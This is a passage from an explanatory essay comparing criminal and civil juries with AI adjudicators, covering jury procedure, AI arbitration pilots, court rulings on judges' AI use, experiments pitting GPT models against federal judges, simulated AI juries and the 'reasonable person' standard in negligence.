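# What juries offer that AI adjudicators lack, and whether citizen panels could supply it in AI oversight

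## The jury, the AI adjudicator and the four functions compared

A jury is a group of ordinary people, chosen at random, who hear the evidence in a legal case and decide it together. When a criminal case goes to a jury, the state cannot punish the defendant unless the jurors agree that the defendant is guilty. In some countries, especially the United States, juries also decide civil cases, in which one party sues another, usually for money. Jurors need no legal training and serve only temporarily.

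An AI adjudicator is an AI system that decides a case under a rule, or drafts the decision that a human then signs. It is one kind of automated decision system, which is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a loan or bail, or whose post a platform removes.

Institutions that offer AI adjudicators promote them as quick, cheap and consistent. Defenders of the jury mostly argue on other grounds. Several of the judges and scholars whose views Lerner (2025) summarises in *The Survival of the Jury* draw on Alexis de Tocqueville, author of *Democracy in America*, who thought jury service was excellent training for the jurors, even if a jury was not necessarily the best way to decide a case. On that view, a faster or more accurate adjudicator could not fully replace the jury, because the jury has political functions as well as legal ones. Four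 of these functions matter for a comparison with AI: community conscience, nullification, a distributed veto and legitimacy. All four depend on details of procedure.

### How a criminal jury decides

The court draws names at random from a list, usually the electoral register, and summons more people than the case needs. The judge excuses anyone who has a tie to the case or clearly cannot be fair. In the United States the lawyers also question the candidates, and each side may strike a set number of them without giving a reason, so the final jury is not a purely random sample. The Supreme Court forbids using these strikes, called peremptory challenges, to exclude people for their race or sex. England has abolished them and allows little questioning, so selection there takes very little time, as Lerner notes. American litigants often pay for jury consultants and rehearse in front of mock jurors.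 Lerner reports the legal scholar Anna Offit's argument that a lawyer who strikes jurors wants a jury partial to the client, and that removing people in the name of impartiality can conflict with representing the community.

The jurors then swear an oath and listen to the case, but do not investigate it themselves. The prosecution presents its witnesses and documents, the defence challenges them and may present its own, and the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear. Before the jurors leave to deliberate, the judge explains the law, including the rule that the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

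Jurors deliberate in a private room, without the judge or the lawyers, and the law protects that privacy afterwards. In England, a juror who discloses the discussion commits a crime, with narrow exceptions, and American courts will rarely consider a juror's account of it as a reason to overturn a verdict.

The number of jurors who must agree varies by jurisdiction. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. In England and Wales, the judge first asks for a unanimous verdict but, after at least two hours, may accept a majority of ten out of twelve. A jury that cannot reach the required agreement is called a hung jury. The judge discharges it, and the prosecutor may retry the case before a new jury.

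If the jurors do agree, they announce a general verdict of "guilty" or "not guilty", without giving reasons. A convicted defendant can appeal, and the appeal court can set the conviction aside, but an acquittal is close to final. American prosecutors cannot appeal against one, and English law permits a second trial only in rare circumstances, such as when there is new and compelling evidence of a very serious crime. A jury can therefore acquit on any ground, and no official can discover the ground or, with those exceptions, undo the result.

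### Grand juries, mixed panels and the shortage of jury trials

The procedure above is for trial juries. The United States also has grand juries, which meet before any trial and decide whether to approve the prosecutor's proposed charges. To approve a charge, a grand jury needs only probable cause to think the suspect committed the crime, a much lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt. It hears only the prosecutor's side, with no judge in the room. In federal cases it has 16 to 23 members, and 12 votes are enough to approve a charge. Lawyers call a refusal to approve the charges a no bill.

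Many legal systems have neither kind. In Germany, lay judges sit beside professional judges and vote with them on guilt and sentence. French courts for serious crimes combine professional judges with jurors drawn by lot. The lay members of these mixed panels never deliberate without the professionals. In the Netherlands, professional judges alone decide criminal cases.

Even where the formal right to a jury is strongest, few cases reach one. About 2 percent of US federal criminal cases go to a trial of any kind, according to a comparative study by Carissa Byrne Hessick that Lerner summarises. England and Wales had the highest rate among the common-law systems in the study, at 17 percent. Hessick found that American prosecutors offer the largest discounts for pleading guilty and have great discretion in offering them. Civil jury trials account for 0.7 percent of the cases that US federal courts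 dispose of, and the other common-law countries have almost abandoned civil juries.

Jury trials are slow today, but they need not be. In the eighteenth century a single judge at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, got through an average of twelve to twenty felony jury trials a day. The jurors, many of whom had served before, went without food, drink, heat or light until they gave their verdict.

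Jury trials are rare, which affects what one can fairly ask of AI. An AI adjudicator introduced today would seldom replace a jury. It would more often replace a single judge, an arbitrator or an official, who also lack most of what juries have.

### AI adjudicators in late 2026

AI systems in and around the courts differ mainly in how much of the decision they leave to a person. The most limited use is research and support, in which the system decides nothing. The judiciary of England and Wales permits AI only in that role. On 9 October 2026, its lead judge for AI, Colin Birss, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits the courts to using AI to support but not replace judicial decisions. Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI* reports that AI may not determine the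 outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must verify and approve any AI-generated material and remains fully accountable for it.

The English pilots have kept to lower-risk work, such as transcribing, redacting, summarising and building chronologies, and have examined how much human checking the outputs need. *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, reports that guidance for judges warns against using AI for legal research or analysis. Support tools fall outside the definition of an AI adjudicator, but the boundary is not sharp, because a judge who reads a summary instead of the full file may never see a fact that would have changed the result.

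Some systems go a step further, with the AI drafting a decision and a human signing it. A prominent example comes from arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, settle it with an award that courts will enforce. In *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers arbitrations, announced a system for two-party construction disputes decided on written documents alone. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with examples that experts had labelled.

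Both parties must agree to use the AI arbitrator. They submit their claims, exhibits and legal authorities. The system extracts the claims and writes a summary, which each party checks for accuracy. A human arbitrator trained in the tool then evaluates the summary and the parties' comments. According to the law firm Dechert, this arbitrator directs the system to generate a legal analysis and a draft award, revises the draft, and issues and takes responsibility for the final award.

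Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* notes that the early service took only low-value cases without live witnesses or complex issues. The American Arbitration Association widened the service during 2026, and its *Commercial Dispute Resolution* page now also offers the AI arbitrator for eligible commercial disputes, still limited to two parties and documents only. In March 2026 the association also launched a simulator that gives a single party an AI-generated decision, for information only, showing how a construction dispute might come out (American Arbitration Association, 2026).

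The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time. These figures look more like forecasts than results. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the system had not issued its first award as of March 2026, in part because both sides have to consent.

A human signature protects the parties only if the signer would notice a bad draft. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) warns that arbitrators may become reviewers of machine output. Gorer points to automation bias, the tendency of people who check a machine's recommendation to accept it even when it is wrong. Gorer also predicts two tiers of justice, with full human deliberation for expensive disputes and AI-driven procedures for cheap ones. The association's system has too short a record to test either prediction.

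The Quebec Superior Court dealt with a failure of this kind in an unrelated arbitration, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, in April 2026. It annulled an award in which the sole arbitrator's AI tool had invented every legal citation. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment over AI-generated reasoning. The court set the award aside for unfair procedure, because the arbitrator had handed to a machine a decision that the parties had entrusted to a person. The false citations alone would not have been enough, since the court held that an arbitrator's error of law is no ground for annulment, as Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* explains. Arbitrators in Quebec may still use AI as an aid.

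An American litigant made a similar complaint about a judge and lost, though on a different legal question. In *Phillips v. Parlade*, a federal case in Nevada, the litigant sued a state judge, alleging that she had relied wholly on AI to issue a ruling. The litigant argued that an order without human thought behind it is not a judicial act, so the immunity that shields judges from damages claims could not cover it. The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, dismissed the suit in August 2026. She reasoned that the act was judicial, however the text was produced, because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function and the dispute arose from a case before the state judge.

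Navarro did not find that the state judge had used AI, nor did she approve of the practice. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who reported the decision in Reason, notes that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal in the state courts or in disciplinary proceedings. The signing judge is therefore still answerable to other judges and disciplinary bodies, but not to the litigant in a damages suit.

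Public authorities issue some fines and tax assessments through fully automated systems, with no human looking at the individual case before the decision goes out. Since 2017, German law has allowed such decisions only where a specific legal provision permits them and the official would have had no discretion. The discretion condition assumes that applying a rule can be clearly separated from exercising judgement, but much of the argument about juries concerns cases where the two are hard to separate.

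AI also checks other AI. A developer may have one model review what another writes or does and block whatever breaks a rule. Each check is a small adjudication, with a rule, a case and a ruling, and there are far too many for people to decide them all. If the two models are copies or closely related, they may go wrong in the same cases, a tendency called correlated error.

### Oversight and the four functions

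An oversight institution is a body that can examine and judge another's decisions, and change or block them. An appeal court is one, and so is a criminal jury, which can block punishment that a prosecutor has decided somebody deserves. A human arbitrator who reviews an AI draft is supposed to be one too. A citizen panel, meaning any body of ordinary people chosen by lot to help oversee AI, would qualify only if its findings had some binding force. Most mini-publics, which are groups chosen by lot to study an issue and make recommendations, can only advise.

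Community conscience is the use of ordinary people's moral judgement to decide what counts as reasonable, dishonest or blameworthy. Legislators leave such words open, and jurors decide case by case what they mean.

In nullification, a jury believes a defendant is guilty under the law but acquits because it thinks a conviction would be unjust. Formalism, its opposite, means deciding by the legal rule alone, without regard to sympathy or consequences.

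Under a distributed veto, nobody can use a power unless many separate people each agree. A prosecutor who wants a conviction from an American jury has to persuade every member, none of whom works for the prosecutor.

Writers often confuse two meanings of legitimacy. An authority has sociological legitimacy if people accept it, and normative legitimacy if it deserves that acceptance. The two can differ, since people may accept an unjust court or reject a fair one.

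### A sceptical review of the civil jury

*The Political Puzzle of the Civil Jury* (Solomon, 2012) examines the theory and evidence behind four justifications of the American civil jury: that it checks government and corporate power, brings community norms into the law, gives the civil justice system legitimacy, and makes jurors better citizens. Scholars had scrutinized these political benefits much less than the quality of jury decisions, which the jury's defenders had largely shown to be about as good as judges' decisions. Solomon tentatively concludes that the political benefits are overstated. Juries also make it harder to treat like cases alike, because they give no reasons and set no precedents.

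The evidence on whether jury service makes people more active citizens is mixed. John Gastil and colleagues, whose research Solomon reviews, found that people voted more after serving on criminal juries but not after serving on civil ones, which Tocqueville had especially praised as a school for democracy. Civil jurors who had found the trial confusing read more about public affairs afterwards but took political action less often. Those who felt they had understood it became more active, though that group was small.

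Solomon also cites the political scientist Diana Mutz, who found that people whose friends and associates held opposing views were more tolerant and less likely to vote. If juries have the same effect, the mix of outlooks that makes a jury representative could put its members off politics. That inference is weak because Mutz studied lasting social ties, and twelve strangers who meet for one trial have no friendships to protect.

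On community norms, Solomon argues that judges could learn what people regard as reasonable from custom, regulations and market information, and could then apply it more consistently than a series of juries. If so, a decider could partly look up the community's standards, and that decider could be software as well as a judge. Judges at the symposium that Lerner describes unintentionally gave this argument some support when they reported that juries prefer clear rules and have special difficulty with damages, which often have no clear rules. Their report casts some doubt on the belief that juries do best with open-ended standards, although putting a figure on an injury is a different task from deciding whether someone behaved badly.

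Not all of the review applies to criminal trials. Solomon calls the criminal jury's check on the prosecutor the clearest example of a political role that the civil jury does not share, and says that any civil counterpart must rest on a very different basis. The criticism therefore applies mainly to community conscience and legitimacy, and much less to nullification and the distributed veto.

Some of Solomon's suggested reforms would apply to any panel of lay people. One is to skip the opening straw poll, since juries that vote early tend to argue over verdicts instead of working through the evidence. Another is to require an 80 percent majority, because dissenters may keep quiet under a unanimity rule for fear of seeming to obstruct, and the others can ignore them under a simple majority. Solomon offers both as preliminary ideas that need more research.

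Solomon also identifies a conflict within legitimacy. Citizens tend to see a jury's decision as fairer than a judge's, but they also see an outcome as fairer when it comes with reasons, which juries don't give. The AI arbitrator produces a legal analysis for each award, but no lay person takes part in the decision.

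## How accurate and consistent juries, judges and AI models are

A jury's first task is to work out whether the defendant did what the prosecutor alleges. Schwartzberg's *Democracy, judgment, and juries* treats this as the jury's core activity, and political benefits, such as the legitimacy that may come from wide participation, as by-products. If AI adjudicators did the core task better, defenders of the jury would have to justify it on other grounds.

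In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the US Supreme Court required states to offer a jury in serious criminal cases, mainly because the right protects people from oppression by the government. Farrell and Givelber (2010) point out in *Liberation Reconsidered* that the Court did not hold that juries find facts more accurately than judges. It did, however, cite research to answer the complaint that jurors cannot follow the evidence.

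In most trials nobody knows for certain what happened, so researchers cannot count a jury's mistakes directly. They instead compare its verdict with someone else's view of the case, usually that of the judge who heard the same trial.

### Judges and juries in the same trials

The research the Court cited was *The American Jury* (1966) by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, the first large systematic study of juries. It covered 3,576 criminal trials from the 1950s. In questionnaires, 555 judges recorded the verdicts they would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 78 percent of the trials.

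In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the study with felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. They asked the judges to write down their own verdict before hearing the jury's. Jurors and lawyers also filled in questionnaires, so the researchers did not have to rely only on the judge's view of the jury. Judges and juries agreed in 75 percent of cases, and the difference from the earlier figure could easily be due to chance.

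| Outcome | Kalven and Zeisel, 1950s | Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000–2001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both convict | 64% | 62% |
| Both acquit | 14% | 13% |
| Judge would convict, jury acquits | 19% | 19% |
| Judge would acquit, jury convicts | 3% | 6% |

(Both columns divide hung juries evenly between conviction and acquittal.)

When judge and jury disagreed, the jury was usually more lenient. The share of disagreements in which the jury was harsher rose from 14 percent in the 1950s to 24 percent in the later study.

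High agreement does not prove accuracy, since judge and jury can both be wrong. But their disagreements limit how accurate they can be, because when one would convict and the other would acquit, one of them must be wrong about whether the defendant did it. In the later study, judge and jury disagreed in 67 of 290 trials (23 percent), excluding hung juries, so their error rates must add up to at least 23 percent. If they were equally accurate, each was wrong in at least 11.5 percent of the trials. This measure is harsh because it counts acquitting a guilty person as a mistake even if the prosecutor's evidence was too weak to convict. The judges' verdicts were also hypothetical, and a judge may take less care when the verdict won't decide the case.

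The averages combine very different local rates. Judge and jury agreed in 88 percent of trials in Los Angeles and 89 percent in Phoenix, but in only 66 percent in the Bronx and 64 percent in Washington. In Phoenix the juries were, if anything, slightly harsher than the judges. Some of this variation may come from the mix of cases, because lawyers who expect local juries to acquit will make different choices about which cases to settle. The researchers picked two of the courts because of concern about hung juries there, so the four courts are not a representative national sample.

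Kalven and Zeisel found a similar level of agreement in civil trials. According to *Decisionmaking About General Damages*, judge and jury agreed on who should win in 79 percent of personal injury cases. Juries were no more inclined than judges to favour the person suing, and the two agreed as often in difficult cases as in easy ones.

### Why juries acquit more often

Kalven and Zeisel relied on the judges to explain why the jury had differed from them. They attributed 54 percent of the disagreements to different assessments of the evidence and 40 percent to the jurors' feelings about the law or the defendant. The rest had other causes, such as facts that only the judge knew. They thought the two main causes worked together, an idea known as the liberation hypothesis. Jurors followed the evidence when it was clear, but when it was close, they felt free to follow their values.

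The judges did not see the juries deliberate, so they were guessing at what had happened. The later study suggests that such guesses are not very good. Farrell and Givelber report that judges predicted the jury's verdict correctly in 81 percent of 264 trials. Predicting a conviction every time would have been correct in 70 percent.

A simpler explanation is that juries need more proof than judges do to convict. Eisenberg and colleagues had judges and jurors rate the strength of the evidence from 1 to 7. In cases that the judge rated from 3 to 5, the jury acquitted 35 defendants whom the judge would have convicted, and convicted only 10 whom the judge would have acquitted. Sorting the cases by the jurors' ratings gave almost the same pattern. When the judge rated the evidence at 4, juries convicted in about half of cases, and judges would have convicted in about 65 percent. Complicated evidence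 or law explained little of the disagreement, which counts against the idea that jurors acquit because they are confused.

An older experiment that Eisenberg and colleagues cite found the opposite. In it, 106 judges and 25 jurors said how probable guilt must be to count as proof beyond reasonable doubt. The judges' average was 89 percent and the jurors' was 79 percent. But the sample of jurors was small, and people's stated thresholds may be a poor guide to how they decide real cases.

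Farrell and Givelber tested the liberation hypothesis using jurors' answers from 289 of the later trials. They found that the evidence and other factors, including sentiment, affected both judges and juries, in a more complicated pattern than Kalven and Zeisel had proposed. Their earlier work on the same trials had found that juries responded more than judges to the defence's case. Jurors were more willing to acquit if a witness supported the defendant's story, if the defendant had no criminal record, or if the defendant had refused to plead guilty and insisted on being innocent, but these facts made little difference to the judges.

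Some of what Kalven and Zeisel called sentiment may therefore be jurors reading the evidence differently from judges. A clean record can make jurors like a defendant, and it can also make them think the defendant is less likely to have committed the crime. Farrell and Givelber ask whether jurors are too ready to believe defendants or judges too slow to recognise innocent ones. The trial data are not enough to tell, because they do not record who was actually guilty.

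### GPT-4o and the war crimes appeal

AI models are easier to test than juries, since a researcher can give them the same case repeatedly and change one detail at a time. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, an appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a military commander of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them, and the question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

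The experiment varied the precedent (an earlier appeal decision) and the defendant's attitude. Half the participants received a precedent under which such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other half received one that required the proof, which favoured overturning the conviction. The defendant either regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four resulting conditions.

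The table gives the share of convictions that each group upheld, worked out from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran report.

| Group | Precedent for upholding | Precedent for overturning | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |

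Sympathy for the defendant strongly affected the judges but had no significant effect on GPT-4o or the students. When the defendant was sympathetic but the precedent favoured conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it 40 percent of the time.

Precedent moved GPT-4o's decisions in the right direction, but the model still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions it should have overturned under the precedent. Posner and Saran's conclusion that it applies precedent correctly is therefore generous. The students followed precedent more closely. The judges upheld more convictions when the precedent favoured overturning them, an anomaly that may come from having only 31 participants.

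The judges were not necessarily wrong, either. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so they were free to reject it, and Posner and Saran concede that a judge might treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's intent. The judges also had only an hour. Three of them wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage, because the trial judgment was too long for it to process and it worked from a summary.

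Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no significant effect on its decisions, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to predict how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes for upholding in every condition.

### GPT-5 and the car accident

Critics of the first experiment pointed out that a war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 federal judges. In that experiment, a passenger severely injured in an ordinary car accident had sued the friend who was driving. Her pain, scarring and similar losses came to $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska law had no cap. The only task was to decide which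 state's law applied.

Three features varied, each with two versions, which makes a 2×2×2 design with eight conditions:

- The court sat either in Wyoming or in South Dakota. Wyoming has a rule, that the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota has a looser standard, that the court should apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both parties lived.
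- The accident happened in Kansas while both parties lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Swapping the states reverses the correct answer, so a judge who always preferred Nebraska law would be right only half the time.
- Either the passenger or the driver was the more sympathetic person. One version of a party might be a paramedic and the other a drug dealer.

GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, 25 in each condition. The judges gave it 52 percent of the time. Sympathy had no significant effect on either.

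The judges' overall score of 52 percent is low mostly because of the South Dakota standard, under which the correct answer is most open to dispute. Of the 48 judges who received that standard, 22 gave the expected answer. The other 13 received the Wyoming rule, and 10 of them applied it correctly.

Posner and Saran use the word "error" to match the original experiment, but they doubt that every departure from the expected answer was one. The legal text behind the South Dakota standard lists several things to weigh, including where the injury happened, and treats the state where both parties live as the likely but not the only choice. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment had all taken place there. That judge seems to have used the discretion that a standard is meant to give.

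Some judges may also have wanted to avoid an unjust result. The judges applied the cap in 31 percent of cases, although the expected answers would have required it in 46 percent. Both judges who avoided the cap in breach of the Wyoming rule cited a public policy exception. Legal realists hold that judges do look beyond the formal rule and sometimes should. On that view, such a departure may be part of good judging, and a model that never departs from the rule could be the worse judge.

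This defence does not apply to all the departures. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 plainly erred by writing that the parties lived in different states. They had considered where the parties lived by the time of the lawsuit, but the legally relevant residence is the one at the time of the accident. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks or colleagues to catch the mistake, so they would probably do better in a real case, but GPT-5 never made it.

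Both experiments compared AI with individual judges, not juries, on questions of law that a judge would normally decide even in a jury trial. Both also supplied written findings or agreed facts, so neither the AI nor the judges had to decide which witnesses to believe. Kalven and Zeisel found that juries mostly agree with judges, but they studied a different task, so GPT-5 beating judges in these experiments does not show that it would beat juries.

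### Unstable answers and repeated mistakes

Posner and Saran gave the accident case to seven other models. Gemini 3 Pro was also correct every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92 percent, GPT-4o 90 percent, o4-mini 79 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 75 percent. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 scored 50 percent, slightly below the judges.

GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent but 50 percent accurate. It was right every time under the South Dakota standard and wrong every time under the Wyoming rule, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived.

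Other models, by contrast, have been inconsistent. In an experiment that Posner and Saran describe, Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win a series of invented legal disputes. The models often gave different answers to exactly the same question, even with the setting that controls randomness at zero, and some did so on up to half the questions. Posner and Saran also cite other researchers who found that small changes in wording could change a model's legal answer.

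GPT-5 showed no such instability in the accident case. Its answers stayed correct when Posner and Saran rewrote the instructions and told it that it was taking part in an experiment. This is good evidence of progress, but a single dispute with a fairly clear answer does not show how stable GPT-5 would be on a close question. That is when a losing party would most want to know whether a second run would have gone the other way.

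One way to make a model's answers more stable is to run it many times and take the majority answer. The reasoning goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose that each of *n* voters, where *n* is odd, has the same probability *p* of being right, and that their mistakes are independent. The probability that the majority is right is then the sum of C(*n*,*k*) *p*^*k* (1−*p*)^(*n*−*k*) over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. If *p* is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

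Majority voting can thus remove random variation, but not a mistake that every copy of a model makes, which is an extreme case of correlated error. A thousand copies of GPT-4.1 would have voted for the wrong state in every Wyoming case.

Juries do not meet Condorcet's conditions either. As Schwartzberg notes, the theorem excludes deliberation, since jurors who have persuaded one another no longer judge independently. Jurors also hear the same evidence and may share the same prejudice. But each jury is a new group of people, so a mistake peculiar to one jury does not carry over to other cases, although a prejudice common in a county can affect many of its juries.

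### Chatbots as jurors

Some researchers have asked models to play jurors instead of judges. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) tested 20 models on JuryBench, in which they played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. GPT-5.4 wrote the juror profiles and 500 disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer checked the cases. Each case had two alternative defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it, and the models decided with and without a statement from the defendant. Wu reports 432,000 decisions, although the design as described would produce 480,000.

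The simulated jurors kept the same verdict after hearing the defendant's statement in roughly 70 to 85 percent of decisions, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the average verdict became more severe after the statement, sometimes because the simulated juror treated remorse as an admission of guilt. The match between juror and defendant affected verdicts more than how moving or remorseful the statement was. Simulated jurors were more lenient towards defendants whose background suited their politics, and conservative ones were harsher overall.

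Wu compared the models with 12 people without legal training, who decided 25 of the cases. The participants' verdicts stayed the same 70 percent of the time, and those that changed became harsher slightly more often than milder. The models showed a similar pattern, but the group of participants was very small. Nearly all of them also placed themselves near the political centre, so Wu could not test whether politics affects people as it affected the models.

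JuryBench cannot measure accuracy, because its cases have no correct verdicts. Its simulated jurors also decided without deliberating together. The bias that Wu found comes partly from the instructions, which told each model that the background of its role might affect its decision. The results therefore show that models can act as partisan jurors when asked to, but not that they would favour people of a certain background when asked to judge impartially. Posner and Saran's models, which played judges, showed no significant effect of sympathy, but the two studies' cases were so different that the role may not be the reason.

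Three chatbots deliberated together in a mock trial at the University of North Carolina on 24 October 2025. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes how law students argued the case live while software transcribed their words for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The prosecution said that the fictional defendant, a 17-year-old Black student, had helped another student rob a younger white boy by standing close and looking threatening. The defendant denied knowing about the robbery.

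At first ChatGPT leaned towards conviction, Claude favoured acquittal and Grok was undecided. After several rounds of discussion all three settled on not guilty, because standing there did not prove that the defendant had meant to help. The law professor Joseph Kennedy, who designed the trial, then revealed that he had based it on a real juvenile case in which he was the defence lawyer. The judge in that case had convicted quickly, and an appeal court had upheld the conviction.

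One trial cannot show whether the AI corrected a biased judge or missed something that a person in the courtroom would have seen. Nobody outside the real case knows for certain whether the real defendant was guilty, and the chatbots received the text of a fictional version acted out by students. They also gave their verdict only once, so nobody can tell whether a second run would have ended the same way. ChatGPT may have changed its mind because of a good argument or because it tends to go along with the others.

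The comparison was again with a judge. In nearly one in five of Kalven and Zeisel's trials, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted. A human jury might well have acquitted this student, although Kennedy expected real trials of the case would often end in a conviction.

### How far accuracy favours either side

For written cases with settled facts and a clear rule, the evidence favours AI. GPT-5 applied the Wyoming rule correctly in all 100 runs, while 3 of 13 federal judges did not. The sample of judges is small, and GPT-4.1 failed on the same rule, so each model needs testing on the law it will apply. Even so, defenders of juries would be unwise to claim that twelve people without legal training would do this work better than the best models.

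Accuracy is no reason to prefer a jury for applying clear rules, but most of a trial jury's work is deciding which witnesses to believe and whether the evidence is strong enough to convict. Juries do this about as well as judges, at least as measured by how often the two agree. The AI studies described here offer no sound comparison on this task, so they give no reason to prefer an AI adjudicator for disputed facts.

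A single accuracy score would also count wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally, which criminal law does not. Proof beyond reasonable doubt is a deliberate choice to let some guilty people go so that fewer innocent people are punished. If juries do demand more proof than judges, they should convict fewer innocent defendants and acquit more guilty ones, and they could make more mistakes in total even while doing what the law requires. Anyone proposing an AI adjudicator for criminal cases would have to measure the two kinds of mistake separately, which none of these experiments did.

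## Community conscience

Jurors draw on community conscience when a legal rule contains a moral word that the law defines only loosely, because they cannot apply the rule without making a moral judgement. A driver who causes a crash has to pay if she failed to take "reasonable" care. In England, taking something is theft only if it was "dishonest", which the jury judges by the standards of ordinary decent people. A doctor there can be guilty of manslaughter if a "grossly" negligent mistake kills a patient, and the jurors have to decide whether the mistake was bad enough to count as a crime.

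Community conscience differs from public opinion, sympathy and nullification. People who answer a poll about a famous trial have usually not heard the evidence or had the legal question explained to them. A juror who finds a shop negligent because the injured customer is poor is acting on sympathy and has not judged how the shop behaved. A juror who sincerely thinks the defendant's conduct was not dishonest is not nullifying the law, since that juror believes no theft took place.

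Outsiders often cannot tell which of these led to a general verdict. The judges in Kalven and Zeisel's study attributed some acquittals to sentiment, but some of those jurors may have interpreted the legal standard differently.

### The haystack case

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) traces the "reasonable person" of negligence law to *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Damp hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and over several weeks people warned Menlove that his stack was dangerous. He said he would chance it, though he later cut a chimney through the hay. The stack caught fire and the cottages burned down.

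The judge could tell the jurors that Menlove had to take as much care as a prudent man would, and witnesses could tell them what he did, what warnings he received and how the fire spread. But no rule specified how far a haystack must stand from a neighbour's house, how many warnings a farmer may ignore, or whether a chimney was enough of a precaution. The jurors had to decide how much danger a man may impose on his neighbours to save himself trouble, and they decided that Menlove had imposed too much.

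Menlove's lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had honestly done his best. The appeal judges refused, because that standard would be different for every defendant. The judges chose a common standard, and the jurors worked out what it required of a man whose haystack was smoking.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand tried to turn the rule into a formula. Under it, leaving out a precaution is negligent if *B* < *P* × *L*, where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of an accident without it, and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose that moving the stack would have cost £5, that it had a one in ten chance of burning the cottages, and that they were worth £200. The expected loss was then £20, so Menlove should have moved the stack. But jurors rarely have such figures, and using the formula means accepting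 the moral view that a pound of the neighbour's loss matters exactly as much as a pound of one's own trouble.

### The argument from membership

The case for giving such questions to a jury instead of an AI adjudicator has three premises:

1. Some legal standards refer to the community's norms.
2. Members of the community know those norms best.
3. An AI adjudicator is not a member of the community.

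The argument also needs the premise that an outsider cannot learn the norms as well as a member can. That is doubtful, since an anthropologist can learn a village's norms very well without belonging to it. Some people who stress membership are instead making a claim about legitimacy, that only a defendant's peers are entitled to judge, however much an outsider knows.

Lawyers also disagree about how far "reasonable" refers to the community's norms. In a 1932 case about tugs that had no working radios and lost their barges in a storm, Hand wrote that some precautions are so necessary that a whole industry's neglect of them is no excuse. On that view, the standard is what people ought to do, regardless of what they usually do. Arbel argues that the answer depends on which legal standard is being applied. Whether a label would mislead a reasonable consumer is close to a question of fact about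 consumers, while negligence concerns both what people do and what they should do.

When lay people judge negligence, they seem to care most about what others do. In an experiment that Arbel describes, the law professor Christopher Jaeger asked 99 people to judge four accidents in which someone had skipped a precaution. He varied whether 90 or 10 percent of people take that precaution, and whether it was worth its cost. On a 21-point negligence scale, skipping a common precaution scored 4.98 points higher than skipping a rare one. Skipping one that was worth its cost scored only 1.1 points higher than skipping one that was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

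If Hand's formula is the right test of negligence, these people were applying the wrong standard, and juries made up of them would excuse an industry's carelessness whenever everyone in it was equally careless. But they were applying the right standard if negligence means falling short of what neighbours expect of each other. The value of a jury's community conscience therefore depends on which definition of negligence is correct, a legal question that no experiment can settle.

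### Which members of the community decide

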